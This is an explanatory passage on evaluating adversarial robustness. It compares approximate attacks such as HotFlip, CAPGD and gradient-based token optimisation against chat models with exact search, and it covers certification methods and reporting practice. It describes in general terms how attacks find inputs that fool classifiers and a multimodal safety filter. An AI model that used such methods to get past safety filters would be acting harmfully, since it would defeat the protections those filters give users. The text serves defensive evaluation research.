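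These averages leave out the cases the solver couldn't finish, which were 11.95 percent of the digits and 16.30 percent of the photographs. Nobody knows how the attacks did on those. If the attacks had overestimated the distance by 50 percent on the missing digits, the overall average for digits would be about 9.6 percent instead of 4.09. The networks were also weak classifiers, because larger ones would have been too slow to solve. With standard training, they labelled only 48 to 56 percent of the photographs correctly.

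### Checking every allowed edit

When a text has few allowed perturbations, a computer can check them all without a solver. *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2020) defines the perturbation set by a list of edits, each with a maximum number of uses, and no two edits may touch the same characters. Suppose the attacker may replace "nice" with a synonym once and swap two neighbouring vowels once. "This house is nice" then has six versions, which end in "nice", "enjoyable" or "pleasant" and contain either "house" or "huose". If the attacker may instead swap up to two pairs of neighbouring characters, a text of 200 characters has at most 19,703 versions. A computer that scores a thousand texts a second would check them all in 20 seconds.

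Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni compared this exact robust accuracy with accuracy under HotFlip, a widely used gradient attack on text. Like the first-order attack of Lei and colleagues, HotFlip uses the gradient to estimate the effect of every edit. It combines the most promising edits by beam search. The results below are for a network that reads news articles character by character and was not trained to resist attacks.

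| Allowed edits | Accuracy under HotFlip | Exact robust accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 71.5% | 60.1% | 11.4 points |
| Set B | 79.0% | 62.5% | 16.5 points |
| Set C | 79.1% | 59.0% | 20.1 points |

With set C, the network misclassifies at least one version of 41.0 percent of the texts, and HotFlip found such a version for 20.9 percent, or about half of them. Even this overstates the attack's success, because the 20.9 percent includes texts that the network gets wrong without any edit.

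HotFlip also ranks sets A and C in the wrong order. In its results, the network appears more robust to set C (79.1 percent) than to set A (71.5 percent), but it is actually slightly less robust to set C. An attack that missed the same share of weaknesses in every set would still rank the sets correctly, but the share HotFlip misses depends on the kind of edit.

### Problems built around a known solution

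Enumeration soon becomes infeasible for language models. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so two free tokens allow about 2.5 billion combinations, and twenty allow about 10^94. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) found that two published attacks mostly failed on a chat model, and they could not use enumeration to tell whether the model was robust or the attacks were weak. To find out whether the attacks could find rare solutions at all, they adapted a method from earlier work and tested the attacks on problems that certainly had one.

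They built each problem from a known solution, using harmless text and GPT-2. They took a passage from Wikipedia, placed many different token sequences in front of it, and recorded how the model continued. Where there were too many sequences to try, they drew a million at random. For example, GPT-2 almost always continues "Barack" with "Obama", but if "The first name [" comes before it, the likely continuation is a closing bracket. They chose the rarest continuation as the target. The attack then had to find any sequence that produces it, in the same search space where brute force had already found one.

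The known solutions had 2, 5, 10 or 20 tokens, and about one sequence in a million produced the target. Carlini and colleagues averaged the results over eight groups of problems, so the published rates don't separate short solutions from long ones, but they do show the effect of letting the attack use more tokens than the known solution.

| Tokens allowed, relative to the known solution | ARCA | GBDA |
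|---|---|---|
| Same number | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| 2 times | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| 5 times | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| 10 times | 30.6% | 9.5% |

GBDA samples tokens with the Gumbel-softmax method, and ARCA changes one token at a time. Every failure in the table is a miss, because a solution exists. The success rates rise with the number of tokens even though the search space grows enormously, probably because the number of solutions grows too.

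For comparison with these rates, if one sequence in a million works, a million random guesses include at least one success about 63 percent of the time. The true chance may be somewhat lower, since the continuation was deliberately chosen as the rarest one seen in the experiment. The comparison is also of little use for judging an attack that tries far fewer sequences. But it shows that a method without gradients could feasibly solve these problems.

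Carlini and colleagues point out that the attacks were designed for an easier task. In these problems, a fixed passage separates the attacker's tokens from the output they must control. The rates are also for two methods as they stood in 2023. Stronger optimisers published later that year succeeded in many cases where earlier ones had failed, so the failures were partly due to weak search.

### Estimates that fall when a better attack arrives

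When a model's true robustness is unknown, a better attack can still show that an earlier estimate was too high. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, tested five kinds of neural network on four tabular datasets on phishing addresses, loans, botnet traffic and intensive care patients. An attack counted as failed if the altered record broke the rules between fields.

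An earlier gradient attack, CPGD, left one network's accuracy on phishing addresses at 91.9 percent. A newer one, CAPGD, reduced it to 10.9 percent with the same limit on changes. On a loan model, accuracy was 68.3 percent under CPGD and 0.2 percent under CAPGD. Across all the models, CAPGD succeeded on 6,597 records where two earlier gradient attacks both failed. Those two succeeded on at most 135 records between them, and CAPGD succeeded on all of those too.

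The new attack, CAPGD, still follows gradients and differs from CPGD mainly in how it searches. It shrinks its steps only when progress stalls, whereas CPGD shrinks them on a fixed schedule. It also carries over some of its previous movement, starts from both the original record and a random one nearby, and fixes certain rule violations after every step. The earlier estimates were therefore wrong because of search details unrelated to the models' robustness.

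On botnet traffic, where records must satisfy 360 rules, even CAPGD found nothing. MOEVA, a genetic search, gave a different picture.

| Network | Accuracy before attack | After CAPGD | After MOEVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabNet | 96.1% | 96.1% | 0.0% |
| VIME | 95.1% | 95.1% | 40.8% |
| RLN | 97.8% | 97.8% | 94.0% |
| STG | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| TabTransformer | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% |

Gradient attacks alone would have made all five networks look robust. RLN's apparent robustness to MOEVA was also a failure of the search. When Simonetto and colleagues doubled the number of search rounds to 200, its accuracy fell below 40 percent, and with 1,000 rounds it fell to zero. Taking more gradient steps or letting the attacker make larger changes made no difference. STG and TabTransformer withstood 1,000 rounds, either because they are robust or because breaking them may take a search that nobody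 has tried.

Genetic search isn't always better. On one loan model, the genetic attack MOEVA left accuracy at 24.1 percent, while CAPGD reduced it to 2.6 percent. Across the whole study, CAPGD succeeded on 477 records that MOEVA missed, and MOEVA succeeded on 953 that CAPGD missed. Simonetto and colleagues therefore run CAPGD first and use MOEVA on the records where CAPGD fails. The combination was the strongest attack in 19 of the 20 cases where a third method was also tested, but it too gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

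### Why the gap varies so much

Approximate attacks on handwritten digits were off by about 4 percent for ReLU networks and by a factor of at least two for tree ensembles. Smoothness explains part of the difference. The output of a ReLU network changes continuously, so an attacker can usually tell from a small step which way the boundary lies. The output of a tree ensemble or a binarized network stays flat and then jumps. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Marro and Lombardi kept the best result from seven attacks, while HopSkipJump and SignOPT were each run alone and used only predicted labels. But LT-Attack had full access to the trees, and the changes it found were still twice as large as necessary.

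A smooth network helps an attacker less when the input is discrete, because the gradient describes the effect of tiny changes and the attacker can only make whole edits. HotFlip attacked a network with usable gradients and still missed about half of the vulnerable texts for one set of edits.

Approximate attacks miss more when edits interact, as the tree searches with different steps showed. Rules between fields can create interactions even if the model has none. In the bank data, a student must be single, so turning a married manager into a student requires changing both job and marital status. A search that accepts only valid records and changes one field at a time would have to make the customer single first, even if that step lowers the score. With 360 rules, such obstacles are probably common, which may be why gradient attacks failed on the botnet data.

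How much an approximate attack misses also depends on how many inputs succeed. Greedy search did well on fragile text classifiers that many different word swaps could fool, but in the GPT-2 problems only about one sequence in a million worked.

Training a model to resist attacks can also increase how much approximate attacks miss. Chen and colleagues note that the exact attack on trees is too slow for efficient training, so developers usually train on examples from approximate attacks. The model may then learn to resist those attacks in particular, as Liu and colleagues' film-review classifier partly did.

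The effect of model size is harder to judge because no experiment here measures the gap as a model grows with everything else held fixed. Marro and Lombardi's networks had at most 80,000 parameters and the smallest GPT-2 has about 124 million, but the two experiments also differ in their inputs, attacks and goals. Varying size alone is difficult because the time needed for an exact answer rises too quickly. When Khalil and colleagues doubled the width of a network, the solver took almost 29 times as long.

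The choice of cases biases the results in both directions. Experiments with solvers keep only the cases that a solver can finish, and these may also be easier for approximate attacks. The GPT-2 test instead looked for rare solutions on purpose. So neither 4 percent nor 89 percent can be applied to another model as a typical error. Correcting SignOPT's distances on the tree ensemble by the 4 percent measured on ReLU networks would still leave them more than 13 times too large.

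## How can robustness be reported when it cannot be computed exactly?

With no typical error to correct an attack's result, the most one can report is a range. The upper end is accuracy under attack. The lower end is *certified accuracy*, the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly and that have a certificate:

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

Suppose we test a classifier on 1,000 inputs. A certification method proves that 620 are robust. The classifier mislabels another 250, either from the start or under attack. The remaining 130 are unresolved, because the attack did not succeed and the method could not prove robustness. Robust accuracy on the 1,000 inputs is therefore between 62 and 75 percent. A stronger attack can lower the upper end of this range, and a tighter certificate can raise the lower end.

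A second classifier with a range of 70 to 80 percent looks better, but the first could still be more robust because the ranges overlap. If the second classifier's range were 76 to 80 percent, it would be more robust on these inputs. The 1,000 inputs are only a sample, so for new inputs of the same kind, each end of a range has an additional uncertainty of about three percentage points.

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) reports lower and upper bounds on robust accuracy for classifiers of film reviews. The attacker could replace each word with one of up to eight similar words, so the median review had about 10^31 possible versions. A genetic search gave the upper bound. These are the results for a convolutional network trained in three ways.

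| Training | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% | 7.8% |
| With random substitutions added | 35.2% | 0.3% | 34.9% |
| To make certificates easier | 75.0% | 74.2% | 0.8% |

The range for the ordinary network is narrow because the attack fooled it on nearly every review, even though the certificates were almost useless. The range for the second network is too wide to show whether the random substitutions helped. That network may be much more robust than the ordinary one, or the genetic search may have missed most of its weaknesses.

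### Interval bounds

Jia and colleagues obtained their certificates by *interval bound propagation*. For each word, the method finds the smallest and largest value of each entry in the word's vector among the allowed substitutes. It then computes an interval for every unit in the next layer. To find the largest possible weighted sum, it uses the upper end of each input with a positive weight and the lower end of each input with a negative weight. It applies the ReLU to both ends of the resulting interval and repeats the process for each layer. The input is robust if the wrong label's highest possible score stays below the threshold.

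Jia and colleagues added rules for gates and attention. When two factors each lie in a range, the smallest and largest values of their product are among the four products of the ranges' endpoints. A softmax weight is largest when its own score is at its maximum and all the others are at their minimums.

The toy problem shows where these bounds become loose. Its score can be written as a small network,

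0.10 + v + 0.50 ReLU(u),

where v = 0.25 b1 + 0.05 b2 + 0.05 b3 and u = b2 + b3 − 1. If each edit can be anywhere from 0 to 1, v is at most 0.35 and u is at most 1, so the score is at most 0.95. This is exact for an attacker who can make all three edits. But the bound is also 0.95 at budget 1, where the true maximum is 0.35, because separate intervals for each position can't express a shared budget.

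Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, account for the budget m, the maximum number of edits. They list every input that is one edit away from the original, then create stretched inputs by multiplying each difference from the original by m. Every real input with up to m edits is a weighted average of the original and these stretched inputs. The method runs both through the first layer, records each unit's smallest and largest value, and uses ordinary intervals for the remaining layers.

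At budget 1 in the toy problem, v is at most 0.25 and u is at most 0, which gives the exact answer of 0.35. At budget 2, the stretched inputs contain each edit twice. Making edit 1 twice gives v = 0.50, and making edit 2 twice gives u = 1. The method adds these two extremes, although no single input reaches both.

| Budget | True maximum | Separate intervals | Stretched inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
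| 1 | 0.35 | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 1.10 |

Both bounds are valid, so one can always use the smaller. In a deep network, combining extremes from different inputs makes the intervals somewhat looser at every layer. Jia et al. and Huang et al. counteracted this by training networks to keep the upper bound on the loss low, which makes the intervals much tighter.

Huang and colleagues also compared HotFlip, the gradient attack on text, with exact answers. Their networks classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the attacker could make up to three typos, each replacing a character with a neighbouring one on the keyboard. To get the exact answers, the researchers scored every allowed version of every sentence, up to 1,436,026 for a single sentence.

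| Training | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under HotFlip | Exact robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| With random typos | 79.8% | 37.8% | 13.7% |
| With HotFlip's attacks | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| To lower the interval bound | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |

When tested with HotFlip, the network trained on HotFlip attacks ranked first. HotFlip found typos that fooled this network on only 4.1 percent of the sentences, but such typos existed for 53.2 percent, so it detected about one vulnerable sentence in 13. The network trained with interval bounds was almost three times as robust.

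For that last network, the interval bounds certified nearly as many sentences as the full search, and needed only two passes through the network per sentence. For the other networks, the bounds were very loose. Interval bounds are therefore most useful when the developer trains the model for them, but this training lowers accuracy. Huang and colleagues' network lost 5.6 percentage points of accuracy on unaltered sentences, and the accuracy of Jia and colleagues' network fell from 89 to 81 percent. Both studies used small networks, and Huang and colleagues expect the bounds to be looser for deeper ones.

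Exact answers may still be possible for a larger model when the budget is small. In *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022) tried every allowed change on BERT, with up to five substitutes per word. BERT withstood every one-word change on 80.0 percent of short film reviews, every change of up to two words on 60.0 percent, up to three on 43.5 percent and up to four on 32.5 percent. On long reviews, proving robustness to three-word changes took an average of 6,448 seconds per text, almost two hours. A report can therefore give exact figures for small budgets and a range for larger ones.

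### Randomized smoothing

*Randomized smoothing* replaces the classifier with one that is easier to certify. The new classifier makes many noisy copies of an input, runs the original classifier on each and returns the majority label. For discrete data, the noise can replace the value at each position, with probability β, by one drawn at random. Let p(x) be the probability that the original classifier labels a noisy copy of x correctly.

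Suppose an attacker changes d positions and turns x into x′. With probability β^d, the noise overwrites all d of them, and the attack then has no effect. Let A be the probability of a correct label in that case. In all other cases, assume the worst, which is that the label is always correct for x and always wrong for x′. Then p(x) is at most β^d A + (1 − β^d), and p(x′) is at least β^d A. Subtracting gives

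p(x′) ≥ p(x) − (1 − β^d).

If the right side is above one half, no attack with d changes can alter the majority label. With β = 0.9, this requires p(x) to be above 0.60 for one change, 0.69 for two and 0.97 for six. The bound can't certify seven changes even if p(x) = 1, because 0.9^7 is less than one half. This much noise leaves only about ten words of a 100-word text unchanged, so the original classifier has to identify the label from those. At β = 0.5 the noise leaves more of the text unchanged, but the bound can't certify even one change.

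The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier. In the toy problem, the original classifier is wrong whenever the attacker makes both edit 2 and edit 3. Suppose the noise has a 0.9 probability of resetting each position to "edited" or "not edited" at random. A noisy copy of the original input then contains both edits with probability 0.45 × 0.45, so p(x) is about 0.80. The bound for two changes is 0.80 − 0.19 = 0.61, which certifies the smoothed classifier at budget 2, even though the original classifier is vulnerable at that budget. The smoothed classifier is perfectly robust because it returns the same label for all eight possible inputs, which also means it can no longer distinguish between them.

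Smoothing works for any model you can run. *EvA* (2025), a study of attacks on graphs, explains that the smoothed classifier changes slowly around an input whatever the original classifier does. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) used random word substitutions to certify BERT and needed only the model's outputs. For graphs and program features, the noise flips bits. *Discrete Randomized Smoothing Meets Quantum Computing* (Wollschläger, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) describes a version with different probabilities for adding and deleting features. This suits data that is mostly zeros, where flipping every bit at the same rate would add far more features than it removed.

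Computing p(x) exactly would require running the classifier on all 2^n noisy versions of an n-bit input. In practice, one samples noisy copies and computes a lower confidence limit on p(x). If 950 of 1,000 copies get the correct label, p(x) is at least about 0.93 with 99 percent confidence, which is enough to certify five changes at β = 0.9. Each certificate has up to a 1 percent chance of being wrong, so 1,000 test inputs could produce up to ten false certificates on average. Drawing larger samples and setting a stricter limit reduces that number. Wollschläger and colleagues propose a quantum algorithm that would need quadratically fewer runs of the classifier for the same precision.

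Smoothing is different from simply testing a model on random changes, which Yang and colleagues did with 5,000 random versions of each text, changing up to a quarter of the words. For 90.7 percent of long film reviews, BERT labelled more than nine tenths of the versions correctly. Yet their attack fooled it on 89.9 percent of such reviews with the same limit on changes. Random tests measure how well a model handles accidental variation, but they can miss the one successful version that an attacker needs.

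### Text and images together

Many inputs combine discrete and continuous parts, such as a caption and an image. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, certify both parts at once. Their method corrupts each token with probability β and adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to the image. The attacker may change d tokens and move the image a distance of up to ε.

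Two separate certificates don't add up to a joint one. This is easiest to see when the noise replaces tokens with a blank. In that case, the formula of Delattre and colleagues reduces to

p(x′) ≥ β^d Φ(Φ⁻¹((p(x) − 1 + β^d) / β^d) − ε/σ),

where Φ(c) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below c, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With ε = 0, this is the simple bound derived above. Take β = 0.9 and p(x) = 0.85, and let the attacker change one token and move the image by one standard deviation. The text change alone leaves a bound of 0.75 and the image change alone 0.51, so both are certified at a threshold of one half. The two together leave only 0.44.

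The general proof finds the classifier that the attack would harm most among all those with the same p(x). It ranks noisy inputs by how much more likely they are to come from x′ than from x. The worst classifier gives the correct label only to the inputs ranked lowest. When the data is purely discrete, many inputs tie, and the cutoff usually falls inside a tied group. The continuous image noise breaks the ties, so a single equation determines the cutoff.

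Delattre and colleagues tested the method on LLaVA-Guard, a large model that flags unsafe combinations of text and images. They built 400 examples in which the text and the image each seemed safe alone but not together. The certificate had to show that the model would still flag an example after an attacker appended tokens to the text and slightly altered the image. With three added tokens and an image change of 0.5, certified accuracy was 38 percent. With five or more tokens, the method certified almost nothing. When the attacker could instead change tokens anywhere in the text, the average certified budget was 0.33 tokens, counting only the 100 examples on which at least one of the compared methods certified something.

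These certificates also depend on a filter that flags an input if more than about one in 22,000 of its noisy copies looks unsafe. Such a low threshold makes "unsafe" decisions easier to certify but could cause many false alarms. The 10,000 copies drawn per input are too few to show that a safe input wouldn't be flagged, because even if none of them looked unsafe, the true rate could still be ten times the threshold. Certifying one example for a range of text budgets took about 500 seconds on an H100, a high-end graphics processor.

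### Certificates from greedy search

Greedy search can also produce certificates if the score has suitable structure. Bao, Han and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding the Robustness Against Evasion Attack on Categorical Data* (2022), propose this for any classifier that meets a "mild smoothness constraint". Orsini and colleagues, a group that shares members with theirs, use a condition of this kind to show that the score is weakly submodular, meaning that its submodularity ratio γ is above zero. If greedy search gains g and the score never falls when an edit is added, the best attack gains at most

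g / (1 − e^(−γ)).

Suppose the score starts at 0.10 and the threshold is 0.50. With γ = 0.8, a greedy gain below 0.22 proves that no attack succeeds. With γ = 0.2, the gain must be below about 0.07 to prove this.

Overestimating γ can produce false certificates, but even the true value can give a useless bound. In the toy problem, the true value of 1/6 gives a bound of about 2 at budget 2, for a score that can't exceed 1. Testing pairs of edits on a real model doesn't solve the problem, because each test gives only an upper bound on γ and the certificate requires a lower bound.

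Orsini and colleagues state that common classifiers meet the smoothness condition because they have finite Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast their scores can change. A finite Lipschitz constant isn't enough for a useful guarantee. The score 0.10 + 0.50 b2 b3 changes at a limited rate between 0 and 1, but edits 2 and 3 do nothing alone, so γ is zero. Writing the clause networks from the hardness proofs with products instead of ReLU units also removes any corners or jumps, yet finding the best attack on them is still NP-hard. A fast certificate that is never wrong must therefore either use a much stronger condition or fail to certify some robust inputs. Until someone proves a lower limit on γ for the model in question, a greedy certificate is conditional, and a report should list it separately from interval bounds.

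### Language models

For large language models, the lower end of the range is usually close to zero. At a thousand runs a second, testing every extra token on GPT-2 takes less than a minute per prompt, but testing every pair takes 29 days. Smoothing certified the safety filter against about three appended tokens, whereas the known solutions in Carlini and colleagues' GPT-2 tests had up to 20 tokens. That certificate also covers only the filter's decision, not the text a language model writes. Evaluations therefore rely on the attack success rate, the share of prompts for which an attack produces the forbidden output.

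Success rates found with different optimisers or different amounts of compute are not comparable, so a table that ranks models by their published rates may be ranking the attacks instead. The same problem is easy to see on smaller models. Yang and colleagues ran three searches on short film reviews with the same word substitutes, including TextFooler, which is a greedy search, and their own beam search, which looks ahead to choose the next word.

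| Attack | Success on a recurrent network | Success on BERT |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 55.0% | 33.8% |
| Particle swarm | 72.3% | 60.7% |
| Beam search with look-ahead | 74.4% | 65.0% |

If one team attacked the recurrent network with TextFooler and another attacked BERT with the beam search, BERT would appear more vulnerable, at 65.0 percent against 55.0 percent. When both models are attacked with the same search, the recurrent network appears more vulnerable under all three searches, as it does in the exact test with up to four changed words.

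A fair comparison between models needs at least one strong attack that none of the developers trained against, adapted to each model's defences. Running the same attack with the same compute on every model is not always enough. It works in this example, but it failed for Huang and colleagues, where the network trained against HotFlip looked best when tested with HotFlip. Developers of language models also train on known attacks, so a standard attack may make the models trained on it look more robust than they are.

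A success rate can be informative even if it isn't comparable with other rates, because every genuine success proves a weakness. Evaluators can therefore pool the prompts on which any attack succeeded against a single model, as long as all the attacks followed the same rules. If one optimiser breaks 20 percent of prompts and another breaks 30 percent, and 10 percent are broken by both, the model is vulnerable on at least 40 percent. This supports claims that a model is weak, but not that it is strong or that it is safer than another.

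A third answer is to publish the attack's success rate at several levels of compute. Readers can then compare two models with the same compute and see whether the rate is still rising. The choice of unit matters because one gradient step takes more compute than one run of the model, and an attacker who only has access through an interface can't take gradient steps at all. A success rate that has levelled off is weak evidence of robustness. In Simonetto and colleagues' tests on botnet traffic, extra gradient steps achieved nothing against a network that a longer genetic search broke completely.

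With language models, unlike classifiers, someone has to decide whether a long answer counts as a successful attack. Evaluators often leave this to another model, the judge. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless answers, and the attack submits 100 independent answers for each prompt. The judge will then report a success on about 63 percent of prompts even if the model never misbehaves. More attempts produce more of these false successes, so people have to check the flagged answers before the success rate can count as evidence. Many systems also choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt may succeed once and fail the next time, and a report has to say whether one success in many tries counts.

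### What a report should state

A reader needs enough detail to tell which inputs the result covers and how hard the evaluators searched. A complete entry for the classifier with 1,000 test inputs could look like the following invented example.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Perturbation set | Up to five words changed, 10 listed substitutes for each |
| Validity rules | Substitutes fixed in advance from the original text; two people checked 100 successful texts, and 93 kept their meaning |
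| Attack | Beam search of width 8, adapted to the defence |
| Compute | Up to 32,000 model runs per search |
| Restarts | Five random starts; the last one broke two more texts |
| Certificate | Interval bounds, no probability of error |
| Result | 620 certified, 90 mislabelled without an attack, 160 successfully attacked, 130 undecided |
| Test with known solutions | Found 46 of 50 |

The perturbation set must not depend on the attack, because the range is valid only if the attack and the certificate refer to the same set. Jia and colleagues had to change an earlier set of rules for this reason. Under those rules, the permitted substitutes depended on the current altered text, so one swap could allow or forbid others, and repeated swaps of the same word could drift away from its meaning. Jia and colleagues fixed the substitutes from the original text and allowed one swap per word. The check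 by human readers also matters, because an attack that succeeds by changing the meaning of a text does not show a weakness in the classifier.

Restarts show whether more searching would break more texts. If each start has a 30 percent chance of breaking a vulnerable text, one start misses 70 percent of such texts and five miss 17 percent. If the last start still breaks many new texts, that suggests the upper end of the range is too high. Evaluators can save compute by running the certificates first and reserving the full attack for texts that are not certified, which number only 290 in the example above. Jia and colleagues certified 1,000 reviews in five seconds, while the genetic attack took more than three hours. Attacking some certified texts is still useful, because a success would expose an error in the certification software.

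A report should state the undecided share separately. If it gives only accuracy under attack, it counts all 130 undecided texts as robust, and if it gives only certified accuracy, it counts them all as failures. It should also state the perturbation set wherever it gives certified accuracy. *Position*, a paper by Cullen, Montague and colleagues on why certified robustness doesn't yet imply security, warns that users' expectations of "guaranteed" robustness can create security risks. The guarantee in the example covers only listed substitutes for up to five words, so it doesn't cover an attack that inserts a new sentence.

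The test with known solutions helps the reader interpret the 130 undecided texts. The optimiser found 46 of the 50 planted solutions, which shows at least that it can search this kind of space. If it had found only five, its failure on the 130 texts would mean very little. But the 92 percent success rate can't be used to estimate how many of the 130 are vulnerable, because the search has already failed on them, and their solutions, if they exist, may be much rarer than the planted ones.
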